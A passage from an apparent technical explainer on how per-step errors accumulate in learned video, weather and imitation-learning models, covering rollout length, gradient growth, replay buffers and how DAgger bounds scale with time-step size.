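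The sum of the per-step errors can be used to predict how much different denoising schedules will degrade a video, without generating the video. This agrees with the chain rule, in which one-step errors add up without a growth factor. But a growth factor shared by all the schedules would not change their ranking, so the result doesn't rule one out.

The team also found a strong correlation between forgetting and loss of quality, but a remedy for one can worsen the other. Po and colleagues point out that making a video more consistent with its history can increase drift, because the model also stays consistent with degraded frames. A higher noise share in Resampling Forcing reduces drift but makes the video less consistent with its history.

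### Shorter time steps need longer training rollouts

A training rollout that covers one second takes 10 network passes at Δ = 0.1 and 1,000 at Δ = 0.001. Koehler and colleagues note that computing time and memory both grow in proportion to the number of steps, because training has to store the intermediate results of each pass. Weather models need especially large amounts of both. A single state in the model of Subramanian and colleagues has about 74 million numbers, and the team had to split the globe between several processors.

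Longer rollouts also make the gradients unreliable. The training gradient contains the same product of response factors that multiplies an early error. If each step enlarges a displacement by 1 per cent, the gradient grows 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps, just as the error does. If each step shrinks it by 1 per cent, only 0.004 per cent remains, so later errors barely affect how the early steps are trained. List and colleagues point out that a network can behave chaotically early in training, even when the real system is not chaotic.

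Cutting the gradient between steps removes this problem and most of the memory use. Some weather models also use a replay buffer, which stores states from earlier rollouts as inputs for later updates. Each update then computes only one new step, though the stored states come from slightly older versions of the network. The number of forward passes still grows as 1/Δ.

Keeping the number of training steps fixed takes less compute, but the rollouts then cover less physical time. Ten steps of 0.001 seconds expose the model only to the drift in the first 0.01 seconds. Blurring depends mainly on the physical time covered, because that determines how uncertain the target is. Shorter rollouts therefore reduce both the blur and the useful exposure to drift.

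DAgger avoids gradients through time, but its guarantee also weakens as Δ shrinks. If the expert needs R seconds to recover from a wrong action, u is R/Δ steps. The number of rounds in the theorem is roughly proportional to u times the number of steps, so it grows as 1/Δ². This growth rate is probably pessimistic, since the kart needed only 15 rounds with laps of about 1,000 data points.

If each step in the wrong place costs Δ seconds, and T is again the duration in seconds, the main term of the bound becomes

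(R/Δ) · ε · (T/Δ) · Δ = RεT/Δ

Correct labels for the learner's own states replace one factor of T in the behaviour cloning bound, εT²/Δ, with the recovery time R, giving εTR/Δ. For a ten-second task with Δ = 0.01 seconds, an error rate ε of 0.001 per decision and a recovery time of half a second, this reduces the bound from 10 seconds to 0.5 seconds. The bound still grows as Δ shrinks unless ε shrinks with it.
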